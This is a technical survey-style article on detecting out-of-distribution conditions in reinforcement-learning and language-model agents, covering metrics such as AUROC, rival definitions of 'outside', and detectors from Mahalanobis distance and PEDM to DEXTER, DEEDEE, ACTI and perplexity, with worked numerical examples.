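# Out-of-distribution detection for reinforcement learning agents and language-model agents: detectors, benchmarks, near-boundary cases and external override

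## What it means for an agent to be outside its training distribution

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when a machine-learning system receives data that did not come from the process that produced its training data. Data from that process are called in-distribution (ID). Much of the research concerns neural networks that classify images, where an alarm means that users should not trust the label. An agent's outputs are actions, and a wrong one can move a robot or spend money before anyone reads it, so the alarm has to come while a person or another program can still take over.

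### Policies, trajectories and language-model agents

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program by trial and error. At each time step, the program receives a description of its surroundings, called the state, and picks an action. The surroundings then move to a new state, and a number called the reward scores the result. Training adjusts the policy, a function from states to actions that is usually a neural network, to maximize the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less.

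A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent's interaction with its environment. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. The transition function is also called the dynamics. Many agents receive only an observation, such as a camera image, instead of the full state. An episode is one run from start to finish, and a trajectory is the ordered record of its states or observations, actions and rewards.

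In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and carry it to a target. With the box used in training, the arm succeeded in 99 of 100 episodes. With a box twenty times as heavy, the same policy succeeded in 82, and in 30 episodes the box fell from more than 10 cm. With a box twice as large in each dimension, it succeeded in 14. Haider and colleagues call this failing silently, because a policy returns an action for any input and nothing in its output showed that the box had changed.

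A language-model agent is a language model placed in a loop with tools, memory and instructions, so that its outputs become actions. Its trajectory consists of messages, tool calls and tool results. In an invented example, a shop lets such an agent pay refunds. The payment tool takes amounts in cents, as the agent's instructions specify, so for a refund of €40 the agent sends 4000. A supplier then changes the tool to take whole euros, and nobody updates the instructions. For the next €40 refund, the agent sends 4000 again and the tool reports success. The customer receives €4,000, although every message in the record looks like hundreds of earlier ones.

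### Scores, thresholds and two metrics

A detector gives each input, step or trajectory an anomaly score, which is higher for less familiar data, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. It measures familiarity against a reference distribution, the data its builder chose to treat as normal. This may be narrower than the agent's full training data, and for a language model it nearly always is, because outsiders rarely know what the training text contained.

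Suppose a detector scores ten test steps, and the tester knows which of them are OOD:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | ID | ID | ID | ID | OOD | OOD | OOD | OOD | ID | OOD |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic) is the probability that a random OOD case scores higher than a random ID case. It equals the area under a curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In this example, five OOD steps and five ID steps make 25 pairs. The OOD steps with scores 5, 6, 7 and 8 each score higher than four ID steps, and the one with score 10 scores higher than all five. The OOD step therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 21/25 = 0.84. Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, it does not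 show which threshold to use.

The false-positive rate (FPR) at 95% true-positive rate (TPR) fixes a threshold, but its meaning depends on which class counts as positive. If OOD is positive, catching at least 95% of the five OOD steps means catching all five, so the threshold must lie just below 5. One of the five ID steps, which scores 9, then sets off a false alarm, giving an FPR of 20%. If ID is positive, accepting all five ID steps puts the threshold just above 9. Four of the five OOD steps then pass as familiar, so the same detector and scores give an FPR of 80%.

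Papers differ on whether in-distribution (ID) or out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs count as positive. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, count ID inputs as positive, so their average false-positive rate of over 60% for detectors based on a classifier's confidence means that the detectors missed most OOD images. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, count OOD inputs as positive, so a false positive is a clean episode that the detector flags. They also report the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC. This gives full credit to a detector whose scores fall when something goes wrong, even though an alarm that fires only on high scores would miss the fault.

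### Why agents differ from image classifiers

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) points out that a policy helps to generate its own future inputs, since every action alters the next state. An agent can therefore leave its training distribution through its own behaviour, unlike an image classifier, whose next picture does not depend on its last answer. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a delivery drone whose engineers gather data with slow, cautious flights. If the drone then flies aggressively, its trajectories change, and what it learned about how others around it move may become dangerously inaccurate.

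Consecutive inputs also resemble one another. A car's vision model may have been trained on shuffled images from many trips in all kinds of weather, but a single trip usually has only one kind. Sinha and colleagues note that this alone makes the inputs from one trip differ from the training mix, even when nothing is wrong.

The dynamics can also shift while every individual state looks normal. This happens with the heavy box, because the arm observes 25 numbers describing positions and movements, and none describing weight. For each fall, Haider and colleagues worked out the last moment at which freezing the arm would have prevented it. A detector that compared single states with training states raised an alarm by then in 10% of cases. A dynamics model that predicted the next state from the current state and action, and scored the prediction error, did so in 43%. Both did poorly, and their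 false-positive rates were 40% and 56%, respectively. When the only change was that the box started near the edge of the table, the single-state detector did better, raising an alarm in time for 92% of the falls, compared with 75% for the dynamics model.

Errors also accumulate. If a policy had an independent 1% chance of error at each step, a 100-step run would contain at least one error with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real errors are seldom independent. For example, Nasvytis and colleagues describe a smudge on a robot's camera lens that distorts every reading in the same direction. Each distortion may be too small to trigger a detector that judges one step at a time, but together they can do serious damage. Researchers testing agents therefore often report the detection delay, which is the number of steps between the start of a shift and the first alarm.

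### Rival definitions of "outside"

An image can count as OOD for a classifier when it shows something outside the classifier's classes, such as an aeroplane given to a network that separates cats from dogs. A policy has no list of classes, and for most states no one can say which action was correct. Sinha and colleagues found no agreed definition of OOD in robotics, and researchers have come to use at least three.

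An input can be defined as out of distribution if it has low density under the training data. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on models that estimate their own uncertainty, describes inputs outside the support of the training distribution, meaning outside the region to which that distribution assigns any probability. In practice, a detector estimates how much training data lies near a new input and treats the input as suspect if there is little. The most extreme version of this definition counts anything that did not occur in training as unknown. Haider and colleagues observe that this version suits strict safety guarantees but leaves no room for generalisation.

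Li and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show why having low density under the familiar distribution is not the same as coming from a different one. Familiar values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar values from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The value −2 has a lower density under the familiar distribution (0.054) than the value 1.5 (0.130), so a density detector rates −2 as more anomalous. But if both sources are equally common, −2 is about 400 times more likely to be familiar than unfamiliar, while 1.5 is 2.7 times more likely to be unfamiliar. A detector with exactly the right density for the familiar data reaches an AUROC of about 0.86. Ranking the values from lowest to highest reaches 0.92, even though it is a very poor model of the data.

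In the example, the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x) matters, and p(x) alone does not determine it. The objection is sound, but estimating p(x | OOD) requires some idea of what the unfamiliar data will look like. Builders usually have none, so they use the density p(x) instead.

Most benchmarks define a point as out-of-distribution (OOD) if it was generated by a different process from the training data. Li et al. frame the question as whether a point comes from a different distribution. In RL, the process is the MDP together with the policy, so any change to the MDP makes the resulting data OOD. Nasvytis et al. and Mittag et al. apply this definition to their test data by labeling every step after a deliberate change as anomalous. This is convenient because the tester made the change and so knows the label.

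It can be hard to say where inputs become out-of-distribution (OOD). In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a set of test images step by step, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. No step clearly marks the point where the images become OOD. Cases close to such a boundary, on either side, are near cases, and cases plainly outside it are far cases.

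The third definition is based on loss of competence. A situation is outside when the system no longer handles it correctly. Guérin and colleagues call this "out of model scope" and argue that safety monitors should detect it, with OOD detection only a proxy. They tested how good a proxy it is by using the true labels to simulate a perfect OOD detector, across 27 OOD test sets and two network designs. When the OOD images showed entirely new classes, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most experiments, because those errors were on in-distribution images. With altered or adversarial images, it missed more errors and also rejected many images that the classifier had labeled correctly. All the experiments used image classifiers, so the percentages may not apply to agents.

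Sinha and colleagues distinguish shifts in the data from a particular model's "domain of competence", and want robot builders to attend to the competence of the whole robot. Mittag and colleagues explain the purpose of detection in terms of competence, but their labels record only whether someone altered the run. Competence is probably what most users care about, but it is harder to label because it changes whenever the policy changes and requires a judgement of what a good action would have been. Haider and colleagues replayed episodes to look for the last moment at which a fall could be prevented. Such replays are one way to obtain competence labels, but they require a simulator that can repeat an episode exactly.

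Work on language models uses the term more loosely. The survey *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) notes that OOD is harder to define for text generation, and suggests a practical definition of data that is irrelevant to the main task or far from normal. The refund request that the shop agent fails on would not count as OOD under this definition, because it is relevant to the agent's task and not far from normal.

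### Sensory and semantic shift

RL researchers also sort shifts by the part of the system that changes, using terms from work on classifiers. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) separates sensory anomalies, where the inputs look different but mean the same, from semantic anomalies, where the meaning is new. RL data have no labels to define the meaning, so Nasvytis and colleagues adapted the terms. In their version, a sensory anomaly changes the agent's observations but not the dynamics, while a semantic anomaly changes the transition function. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle that trained by day and drives at night for the first type, and a change in its tyres' grip for the second. *DEEDEE* (2025), which presents a fast RL detector, uses the same terms and gives wind and gravity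 as semantic examples. The change to the shop's refund tool was also semantic, because the messages stayed the same but their effect changed.

Older papers use different terms. According to Nasvytis and colleagues, Danesh and Fern used "sensor-injected" and "dynamics-injected" anomalies in 2021, Müller and colleagues referred only to anomaly detection, and a 2023 paper by Haider's group reserved "OOD" for severe changes to the MDP, which left no term for a corrupted observation. Anyone comparing results across these papers has to check whether each paper's definition includes sensor faults.

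Some situations are both. In a hailstorm, ice blurs a self-driving car's cameras and makes the road slippery. Others fit neither term well. Starting the box near the table's edge changes only the distribution of starting states, not the accuracy of the observations or the physics. Haider and colleagues still list it among their semantic perturbations.

### Detection, generalisation and danger

Detecting a shift is a different aim from performing well under it, which is called OOD generalisation. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes OOD generalisation as the search for a model that does best on test data whose distribution differs from the training data. The two aims can conflict. Li and colleagues trained one image classifier normally and another with outlier exposure, which shows the network unrelated images and teaches it to be unsure about them.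 Outlier exposure improved detection on most of their tests with new classes, but it lowered accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by over 10%. Good performance under a shift can also make detection less necessary. For example, a drone that flies equally well by day and night may not need an alarm at dusk. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) notes that an alarm gives little information about how the system will behave after the shift.

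Novelty is also different from danger. *TrajAD* (2026), which trains a model to find faulty steps in the trajectories of language-model agents, includes a run in which the agent needlessly repeats a cleaning action. The repeated step is anomalous but does not change the final result. Familiar situations can also lead to harm, as the errors on familiar images showed, and Sinha and colleagues add that a model may fail on rare inputs even when the distribution has not shifted.

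All 100 heavy-box episodes were OOD because the box weighed twenty times what it had in training. The arm dropped the box in 30 episodes but failed its task in only 18, so in at least 12 it dropped the box and still delivered it. A detector that raised an alarm in all 100 episodes would detect the shift perfectly, but in the 70 episodes without a dangerous fall it would interrupt an arm that was not going to drop anything.

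## Choosing a detector for a reinforcement learning agent

A detector can respond only to a shift that changes the data it reads. Some detectors for reinforcement learning agents read one state at a time, while others read a window of recent steps or a transition (a state, the agent's action and the next state). Nearly all learn only from clean runs.

### Single states

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a state lies from the average training state, allowing for the way the training data spread. The builder computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the clean states, and a new state x gets the score

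z = (x − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (x − μ)

The small term λI keeps the inverse stable when the clean data hardly vary in some direction.

Suppose a landing craft descends fast when high and slowly when low. Its height and descent speed, each rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, have a correlation of 0.9. Without the λI term, a state with height h and speed v scores (h² + v² − 1.8hv) / 0.19. The state (1, 1), high and fast, scores 1.05. The state (1, −1), high and slow, scores 20, although both lie 1.41 from the mean. If the clean states follow a normal distribution, 59% of them score above 1.05 and about one in 22,000 scores above 20. Checking height and speed separately would pass both states, since each value is only one standard deviation from its mean.

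The formula treats the clean states as a single elliptical cloud. The angle and speed of a steadily swinging pendulum, plotted together, trace a loop around the point that represents it hanging still. That point is the mean of the data, so it scores 0, which marks it as the most familiar state possible, even though the swinging pendulum is never in that state.

Kernel density estimation (KDE) avoids this error by placing a small bump K on each of the n training states and adding the bumps up:

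p̂(x) = (1 / (n hᵈ)) Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ) / h), z = −log(p̂(x) + ε)

Here d is the number of dimensions of the state, h sets the width of the bumps, and the small constant ε prevents a logarithm of zero. The resting pendulum is far from every bump, so it scores high. The method needs far more data as d grows, because the training states become sparser. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared fifteen detectors in six simulated tasks, with ten separately trained policies for each task. In LunarLander, a landing task whose state has 8 numbers, KDE reached an average AUROC of 0.816 and Mahalanobis distance 0.753. In Humanoid, a walking-robot task whose state has 45 numbers, KDE fell to 0.666 while Mahalanobis distance reached 0.959.

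An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a short code, f(x), and reconstructs the input from that code with a second function, g. The score is the reconstruction error, z = ‖x − g(f(x))‖². A network trained on clean states should reconstruct them better than strange ones, but a flexible network sometimes reconstructs strange states well too. In the same comparison, the autoencoder averaged 0.861 over the six tasks, against 0.827 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.715 for KDE.

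State detectors suit faults that push readings out of their usual range or combination, such as a sensor that drops to zero. They miss the heavy box, and they miss observations that arrive a few steps late, because each late state was normal when it occurred. They can also mistake rare but harmless phases of a task for faults. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) tested detectors on CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and on Pusher, where a robot arm pushes an object. Both tasks begin with a short movement into a stable position. Few training states come from that movement, so density detectors rated it as more unusual than the later steps, which contained the fault. With faults of only 1%, a detector based on a normal distribution scored AUROCs of 0.27 and 0.23, far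 below chance.

### Transitions

Most transition detectors train a forward dynamics model, usually a neural network, to predict the next state, as in the heavy-box tests.

Ensemble disagreement trains M of these models, each on its own random resample of the clean transitions, and measures how far their predictions ŝₘ spread around their average s̄:

z = (1/M) Σₘ ‖ŝₘ − s̄‖²

The models tend to agree where they had plenty of data and to differ elsewhere. The formula does not include the next state that actually occurred, so if the box becomes heavier while the current state and action look familiar, the score does not change. It can rise only after the changed motion has carried the arm into unfamiliar states.

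The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), which Haider and colleagues introduced in 2023, puts the observed next state into the score. It uses five neural networks, each trained on a resample of the data. Each network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for every number in the next state, and training minimises

(log σ²) / 2 + (s′ − μ)² / (2σ²)

summed over those numbers, where s′ is the observed value. A network can lower this loss by giving a large variance where outcomes are truly random, but the first term penalises it for doing so everywhere. At each step the detector draws 200 possible next states from each network, 1,000 in all, and takes the smallest mean squared error:

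z = min over all samples ŝ of (1/d) ‖s′ − ŝ‖²

In an invented example, three samples give predicted heights of 98, 100 and 102 cm for the box at the next step. If the observed height is 101 cm, the smallest squared error is 1. If the box has dropped to 80 cm, the smallest squared error is 18² = 324. The disagreement score is (4 + 0 + 4) / 3 = 2.67 in both cases.

Taking the minimum means that one accurate prediction in 1,000 is enough for a transition to count as familiar. This suits environments where the same action can have several outcomes, and Haider and colleagues found that it worked better than the mean, median or maximum. It also limits how many samples are useful, because if there are enough, one will land near any outcome, including a faulty one. Haider and colleagues did not have this problem with 200 samples per network.

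The other two tasks were HalfCheetah, a running robot, and Reacher, an arm that moves to a target. For every task, the researchers recorded 50 clean episodes of a trained agent, using 90% of the data to train the models and the rest to set a threshold. They then introduced a fault at a random moment in each test episode. Some faults changed the mass of the robot's parts or pushed on one part of its body. Others scaled its actions, offset them or added noise to them. Minor faults changed the original values by 1%, and severe ones by up to 100%.

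| AUROC | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM, minor faults | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| PEDM, severe faults | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Distance to nearest training transitions, severe faults | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Spread of PEDM's own predictions | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The bottom row gives results for a score that ignores the observed next state. Haider and colleagues suspect that the networks often make the same confident mistake, so their predictions stay close together even when they are wrong. The detector in the third row uses no neural network. It combines the state, action and next state into one long vector and finds the closest vectors in the training data. It equals PEDM on HalfCheetah, so it is a useful check on whether a learned model is worth the extra work.

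PEDM's failure to detect minor faults mattered little in these tests, because the agent's reward changed by 1% or less. Its failure to detect slow faults is more serious. On sensor faults that Danesh and Fern had designed, PEDM detected added noise almost perfectly in all seven tasks, but its AUROC for a slowly drifting sensor was 0.57 in CartPole and 0.63 in Walker, a walking robot. The agents also lost little reward from the drift, but it may eventually matter if it continues.

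The detector must use the action the policy commanded. If a motor is stuck and the log records the action the motor carried out, a forward model may predict the result correctly, which keeps the error low.

PEDM became the baseline for later detectors. In the 2026 comparison by Mittag and colleagues, it averaged 0.917, while a single forward model that predicts one next state, without variances or an ensemble, averaged 0.911, so the ensemble added almost nothing on the faults they tested. Haider and colleagues found that both the ensemble and the predicted variances helped more clearly on HalfCheetah with an external force.

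Every detector that scores prediction error also misses some cases that state detectors handle well. An agent can enter a region it never visited in training, but the physics there are the same and the model still predicts each step correctly. The box that started near the table's edge was one example.

### A guarantee on transitions

In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) count an agent as out of distribution if it reaches states it rarely saw in training or if the environment's transition function has changed. Their detector, COTD, uses five conditional variational autoencoders. Each compresses the next state s₂ into a random code and reconstructs it, given the previous state s₁. The action is not an input, because the policy picks it from s₁. A transition that was rare in training should have a large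 reconstruction error, whether the state or the environment is unfamiliar.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a method that compares a new score with the ranked scores of a calibration set. The detector collects the five rebuilding errors at each of M clean steps and sorts all 5M errors in ascending order. The builder picks δ, and the threshold is the error at position δ × 5M. At deployment, the detector raises an alarm if all five new errors are at or above the threshold. Prashant and colleagues state that this guarantees a true-positive rate of 1 − δ.

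With δ = 0.05, the threshold is the 5th percentile of the clean errors. About 95% of clean errors exceed it, and the claimed guarantee requires errors from unfamiliar transitions to exceed it at least as often. The calibration data can't show whether they do, because the data contain no unfamiliar transitions. The assumption is often reasonable, but a fault that jams a robot in place may make the next state unusually easy to reconstruct, which would lower the error. The guarantee also requires the clean steps used for calibration to be representative of clean steps in deployment.

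Even when both assumptions hold, the alarm goes off only if all five errors exceed the threshold. If each exceeds it with probability 0.95, the probability that all five do can be as low as 1 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.75. The same arithmetic applies to clean steps, so under the published procedure at least 75% of them would set off an alarm at δ = 0.05. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed true-positive rate brings a high false-positive rate, and offer the ensemble as a partial remedy. Setting δ to 0.95 would limit false alarms to 5%, but the guaranteed true-positive rate would then be at most 5%.

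Conformal calibration gives a more useful guarantee about false alarms, and it requires no assumptions about faults. If the threshold is the 95th percentile of clean calibration scores, and a new clean score is equally likely to hold any rank among them, the probability of a false alarm is about 5%. Applying this to agents requires care because neighbouring steps in an episode are similar, so many steps from a few episodes provide less information than the same number of independent samples.

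COTD's test results are AUROCs, so they do not depend on the guarantee. Prashant and colleagues ran 2,000 episodes in each of four tasks and left half of the episodes unaltered. On changed environments, COTD scored 0.762 against PEDM's 0.648 in LunarLander, and 0.814 against 0.799 in Ant, a four-legged robot. But when the agent's actions were randomly disturbed, DEXTER, a detector that analyzes windows of time, scored higher than COTD in three of the four tasks.

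UBOOD, a detector from 2019, uses the agent's uncertainty about the value of its own actions. It nearly matched COTD on rarely visited states in LunarLander (0.850 against 0.852) and beat it in Pendulum (0.823 against 0.797). Its scores for changed physical parameters were much lower, falling to 0.376 in Ant. An agent's uncertainty reflects the environment it trained in, so it may not rise when that environment changes.

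### Time

Small errors that persist, like those from the smudged lens, call for a detector that adds up evidence over many steps. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a method from industrial quality control that E. S. Page published in 1954. It follows a number eₜ, such as a sensor reading or a model's prediction error, and adds up the amount by which it exceeds its normal mean ν:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − k)

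The allowance k makes the sum fall back to zero during normal operation. Take ν = 0, k = 0.5 and a threshold of 5. A fault that raises eₜ from 0 to 1 adds 0.5 at every step, so the sum passes 5 on the eleventh step. A single spike of 4 lifts the sum to 3.5, which falls back to zero over the next seven steps without an alarm. CUSUM therefore suits lasting shifts and misses brief ones. The choice of eₜ matters more than the formula. When Mittag and colleagues applied CUSUM to the raw state, it averaged only 0.740, which is unsurprising because a moving robot's coordinates change so much in normal operation.

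DEXTER, which Nasvytis and colleagues introduced in 2024, looks for changes in the pattern of recent readings. It takes the last ten values of each state dimension and uses the tsfresh software library to compute 794 features. These include the median, the number of peaks and the autocorrelation, which measures how strongly each value resembles earlier ones. An isolation forest then scores the features. This method repeatedly splits the training data at random values and treats a point as anomalous if it takes only a few splits to separate it from the rest. DEXTER trains one forest per dimension and averages their scores.

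A variant called DEXTER+C feeds the scores into a CUSUM. To set its threshold, the builder records the highest sum in each clean episode and picks the value that only 1% of those episodes exceed.

Nasvytis and colleagues built their tests around faults that leave a pattern over time. They generated noise in which each value depends on the one before,

Yₜ = φ Yₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where εₜ is fresh random noise, or on the value two steps back, Yₜ = φ Yₜ₋₂ + εₜ. In the simplest scenario, ARTS, the agent observes only this noise. ARNO adds it to the agent's observations, like a dirty lens, and ARNS adds it to the state before each transition, which changes the dynamics. They trained each ARNO and ARNS agent in the presence of uncorrelated noise, at levels that cost about 1%, 25% or 50% of the reward. At a random moment in a test episode, the noise became correlated but kept the same size.

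ARTS shows why a one-step detector misses a change from uncorrelated to correlated noise. In uncorrelated noise, the current value doesn't help predict the next, so a forward model trained on it learns to always predict the mean. When the noise becomes correlated, the model's error is still the size of the noise, which has not changed. PEDM scored 0.51 with one-step correlation and 0.50 with two-step correlation, while DEXTER scored 0.89 and 0.83.

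Even a better model would not help detect two-step correlation, because neighbouring noise values remain independent and the pattern appears only across three readings. This fits the results for Reacher in ARNO, where PEDM scored between 0.81 and 0.87 on one-step correlation but 0.50 or 0.51 on two-step correlation. DEXTER had the best AUROC in 28 of the 30 ARNO and ARNS tests, but it was close to guessing on one-step correlation in Reacher's dynamics, with scores from 0.51 to 0.56.

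On the older faults from Haider and colleagues, PEDM did far better than DEXTER whenever the fault was severe and affected the actions. With a severe action offset, PEDM scored 1.0 in CartPole and 0.98 in Reacher, while DEXTER scored 0.71 and 0.66. Nasvytis and colleagues reported that DEXTER generally did better on minor faults, scoring between 0.71 and 0.76.

Oddly, DEXTER scored higher on the 1% fault than on the severe version of the same fault in nine of ten comparisons. DEXTER+C also flagged the minor version sooner in eight of the ten. Nasvytis and colleagues attribute DEXTER's weakness on severe faults to the window of readings it needs, but the window is the same length for both versions.

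DEXTER processes each dimension separately, so it can miss a fault that alters only the relation between two sensors. Averaging the scores weakens the signal from a fault in one sensor of many. DEXTER is also slow to train.

### Two statistics instead of 794

The October 2025 paper *DEEDEE* presents a detector that keeps DEXTER's windows and isolation forests but replaces the 794 features with two. The first is the mean of the window. The second measures how similar the latest reading is to the earlier ones:

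k = c · exp(−D / σ²), D = Σ (latest reading − earlier reading)²

where c and σ are settings. With c = 1.5 and σ² = 16, a steady window of 2, 2, 2, 2 has mean 2 and similarity 1.5. An oscillating window of 0, 4, 0, 4 has the same mean, but D is 32 and the similarity drops to 0.20. A window of 6, 6, 6, 6 has similarity 1.5 again and differs only in its mean.

DEEDEE's published tables show that it beat PEDM in 11 of 12 ARNO tests and all 12 ARNS tests. It beat DEXTER in six ARNO tests, lost five and tied one, and it beat DEXTER in ten of the 12 ARNS tests. DEEDEE trained in about two seconds, compared with four minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

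*DEEDEE* does not explain why two features that ignore the order of most readings can detect correlated noise. For pure noise, simple arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose the noise has variance 1 and the window holds ten readings. If the readings are independent, each of the nine squared differences in D averages 2, so D averages 18. With one-step correlation and φ = 0.95, the latest reading is closer to the others and D averages about 4. The variance of the window mean also rises from 0.10 to about 0.85, because correlated errors cancel less. With two-step correlation, D still falls to about 11. The two features therefore respond to autocorrelation without measuring it directly.

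*DEEDEE* concludes more broadly that many kinds of anomaly affect trajectories through a few low-order statistics. Its results on the older faults give that claim less support. On four of the five severe Reacher faults, PEDM scored between 0.95 and 0.99, while DEEDEE scored between 0.65 and 0.72. DEEDEE also scored the same on the minor and severe versions of four of the five fault types. A detector that responded to the fault should detect a severe change of up to 100% more easily than a minor change of 1%. A policy that corrects for a fault can keep its states looking ordinary, and neither of DEEDEE's features includes the action, which would reveal the correction.

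### Averaging transition scores

The newest of these detectors combines a forward model with averaging over time. Mittag and colleagues started from the physical idea that a fault might change how likely a transition is compared with its reversal. Their detector, ACTI, uses one network to predict the next state and another to recover the previous one, and scores the difference between the two log-likelihoods. To check whether the reversal mattered, they also built ACTI-Forward, which has only the first network.

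ACTI-Forward starts from ℓₜ = −log q(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), where q is the probability density that the forward model gives the observed next state. It compares this value with clean runs at the same point in the episode:

zₜ = |ℓₜ − μ(t)| / σ(t)

where μ(t) and σ(t) are the mean and standard deviation at step t of the clean runs. The anomaly score is the average of the last 20 values of zₜ. Because of the absolute value, a transition that is unusually predictable also raises the score, so a jammed robot need not escape.

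ACTI had the highest average AUROC of the fifteen detectors, 0.958, and scored a transition in 1.7 microseconds, compared with 222 microseconds for PEDM. ACTI-Forward raised alarms sooner than ACTI, and its AUROC was not significantly different. Mittag and colleagues therefore recommend ACTI-Forward, the simpler version, and report no benefit from the idea that had motivated the work. At a middle level of severity, averaging over 20 steps instead of using one raised AUROC by 0.040, and comparing with the same point in clean runs added 0.009. Including the action added 0.010 across all levels. PEDM scored each transition alone in this comparison, so the lack of averaging may explain part of its lower AUROC.

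The averages cover only four faults: noise, missing readings, a sudden jump in the readings and a stuck actuator. Mittag and colleagues produced the first three by altering recorded observations after the run, so the ranking is weak evidence about how the detectors handle changes in mass or friction. The clean profile μ(t) also relies on episodes starting in a similar way and following a similar schedule. A warehouse robot that works all day has no such episodes, so its builder would need a single overall mean or a separate profile for each phase of the work.

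### Matching detectors to shifts

For an agent whose state is a list of measurements, a single forward model with its error averaged over recent steps is a sensible first detector. Thirty clean episodes were enough to train one in the 2026 comparison, which used separate episodes for the clean profile and the threshold. A Mahalanobis distance on the state and action together takes little compute and can detect unfamiliar regions where the physics are unchanged. When Mittag and colleagues combined such a distance with ACTI, the average score did not improve, although the score in Acrobot, a swinging two-part arm, rose from 0.951 to 0.966. None of their four faults involved an agent entering unfamiliar regions under normal physics, the case the distance is meant for.

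Nasvytis and colleagues suggest running a window detector beside a one-step detector. Each added detector brings more false alarms, so a builder should add one only for a shift that the agent could plausibly encounter. Some shifts have no good detector yet. No detector that Mittag and colleagues tested in OOD-RL-Bench exceeded an AUROC of 0.70 on delayed observations or on dynamics that change after only one of the agent's actions.

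| Shift | Example | Detector to try first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings leave their usual range or combination | A sensor drops to zero | Mahalanobis distance, or KDE if the state has few dimensions | Flags rare but harmless phases |
| Unfamiliar region, unchanged physics | A box starts near the table's edge | Mahalanobis distance on state and action | Misses gaps inside the cloud of training data |
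| Strong change in dynamics or actions | A motor pushes twice as hard | Forward-model error or PEDM | PEDM's alarms can come late with its usual threshold |
| Slow or slight lasting change | A joint wears out | Forward-model error, averaged or summed with CUSUM | Needs many steps |
| Noise becomes correlated over time | A smudge covers part of a lens | DEEDEE or DEXTER | Weak on severe action faults |
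| Observations arrive late | A network connection slows down | PEDM | Modest accuracy |
| Dynamics change after one action only | One of several engines weakens | PEDM, with tests on that action | Close to chance in published tests |

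## Choosing a detector for a language-model agent

Most detectors for reinforcement learning agents read a list of measurements. A language-model agent reads instructions, web pages, screenshots and tool results instead, and its builder can compute an anomaly score from five kinds of data:

| Data | Example of an anomaly in the shop agent | What the builder needs |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A customer asks for help with a tax return | The text |
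| Screen or tool result | The payment tool returns an unknown error page | The text or image |
| Hidden activations (the numbers that the model's inner layers compute) | A request produces activations unlike those of earlier requests | The model's weights |
| Output probabilities | The model gives its chosen tool call a probability of only 0.2 | The weights, or an interface that returns probabilities |
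| Sequence of actions | The agent pays a refund before looking up the order | A log of the run |

Access to the model limits which detectors a builder can use. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, obtained output probabilities for GPT-4o through OpenAI's API but could not get them for the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. A builder who uses a closed model can still score the text and the log, and can run a second, open model over the text to get that model's activations and probabilities.

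None of these five kinds of data changes when the shop's payment tool switches from cents to euros. To catch that fault, the builder would need data from outside the run, such as the balance of the shop's account.

### Perplexity

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity summarises these probabilities over a text of T tokens:

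PPL(x) = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

A token's surprisal is −log p, and perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal. A text in which every token has probability 0.5 has a perplexity of 2.

The average can hide a single strange token. Suppose the payment tool usually replies with 50 tokens, one of which is the currency code EUR. One day the code is JPY, which the model gives a probability of 0.0001. Another day, the supplier makes a harmless change to the reply's wording, and every token becomes slightly less predictable.

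| Reply | Token probabilities | Perplexity | Highest surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.5 for all 50 | 2.00 | 0.69 |
| Wrong currency | 0.5 for 49, 0.0001 for one | 2.37 | 9.21 |
| Reworded | 0.4 for all 50 | 2.50 | 0.92 |

Any perplexity threshold low enough to catch the wrong currency also flags the harmless rewording. In a 500-token reply, the wrong currency would raise perplexity only to 2.03. The highest token surprisal easily separates the cases, but it also rises for every rare surname and order number. Comparing each field of a tool result with the same field in clean runs avoids some of these false alarms.

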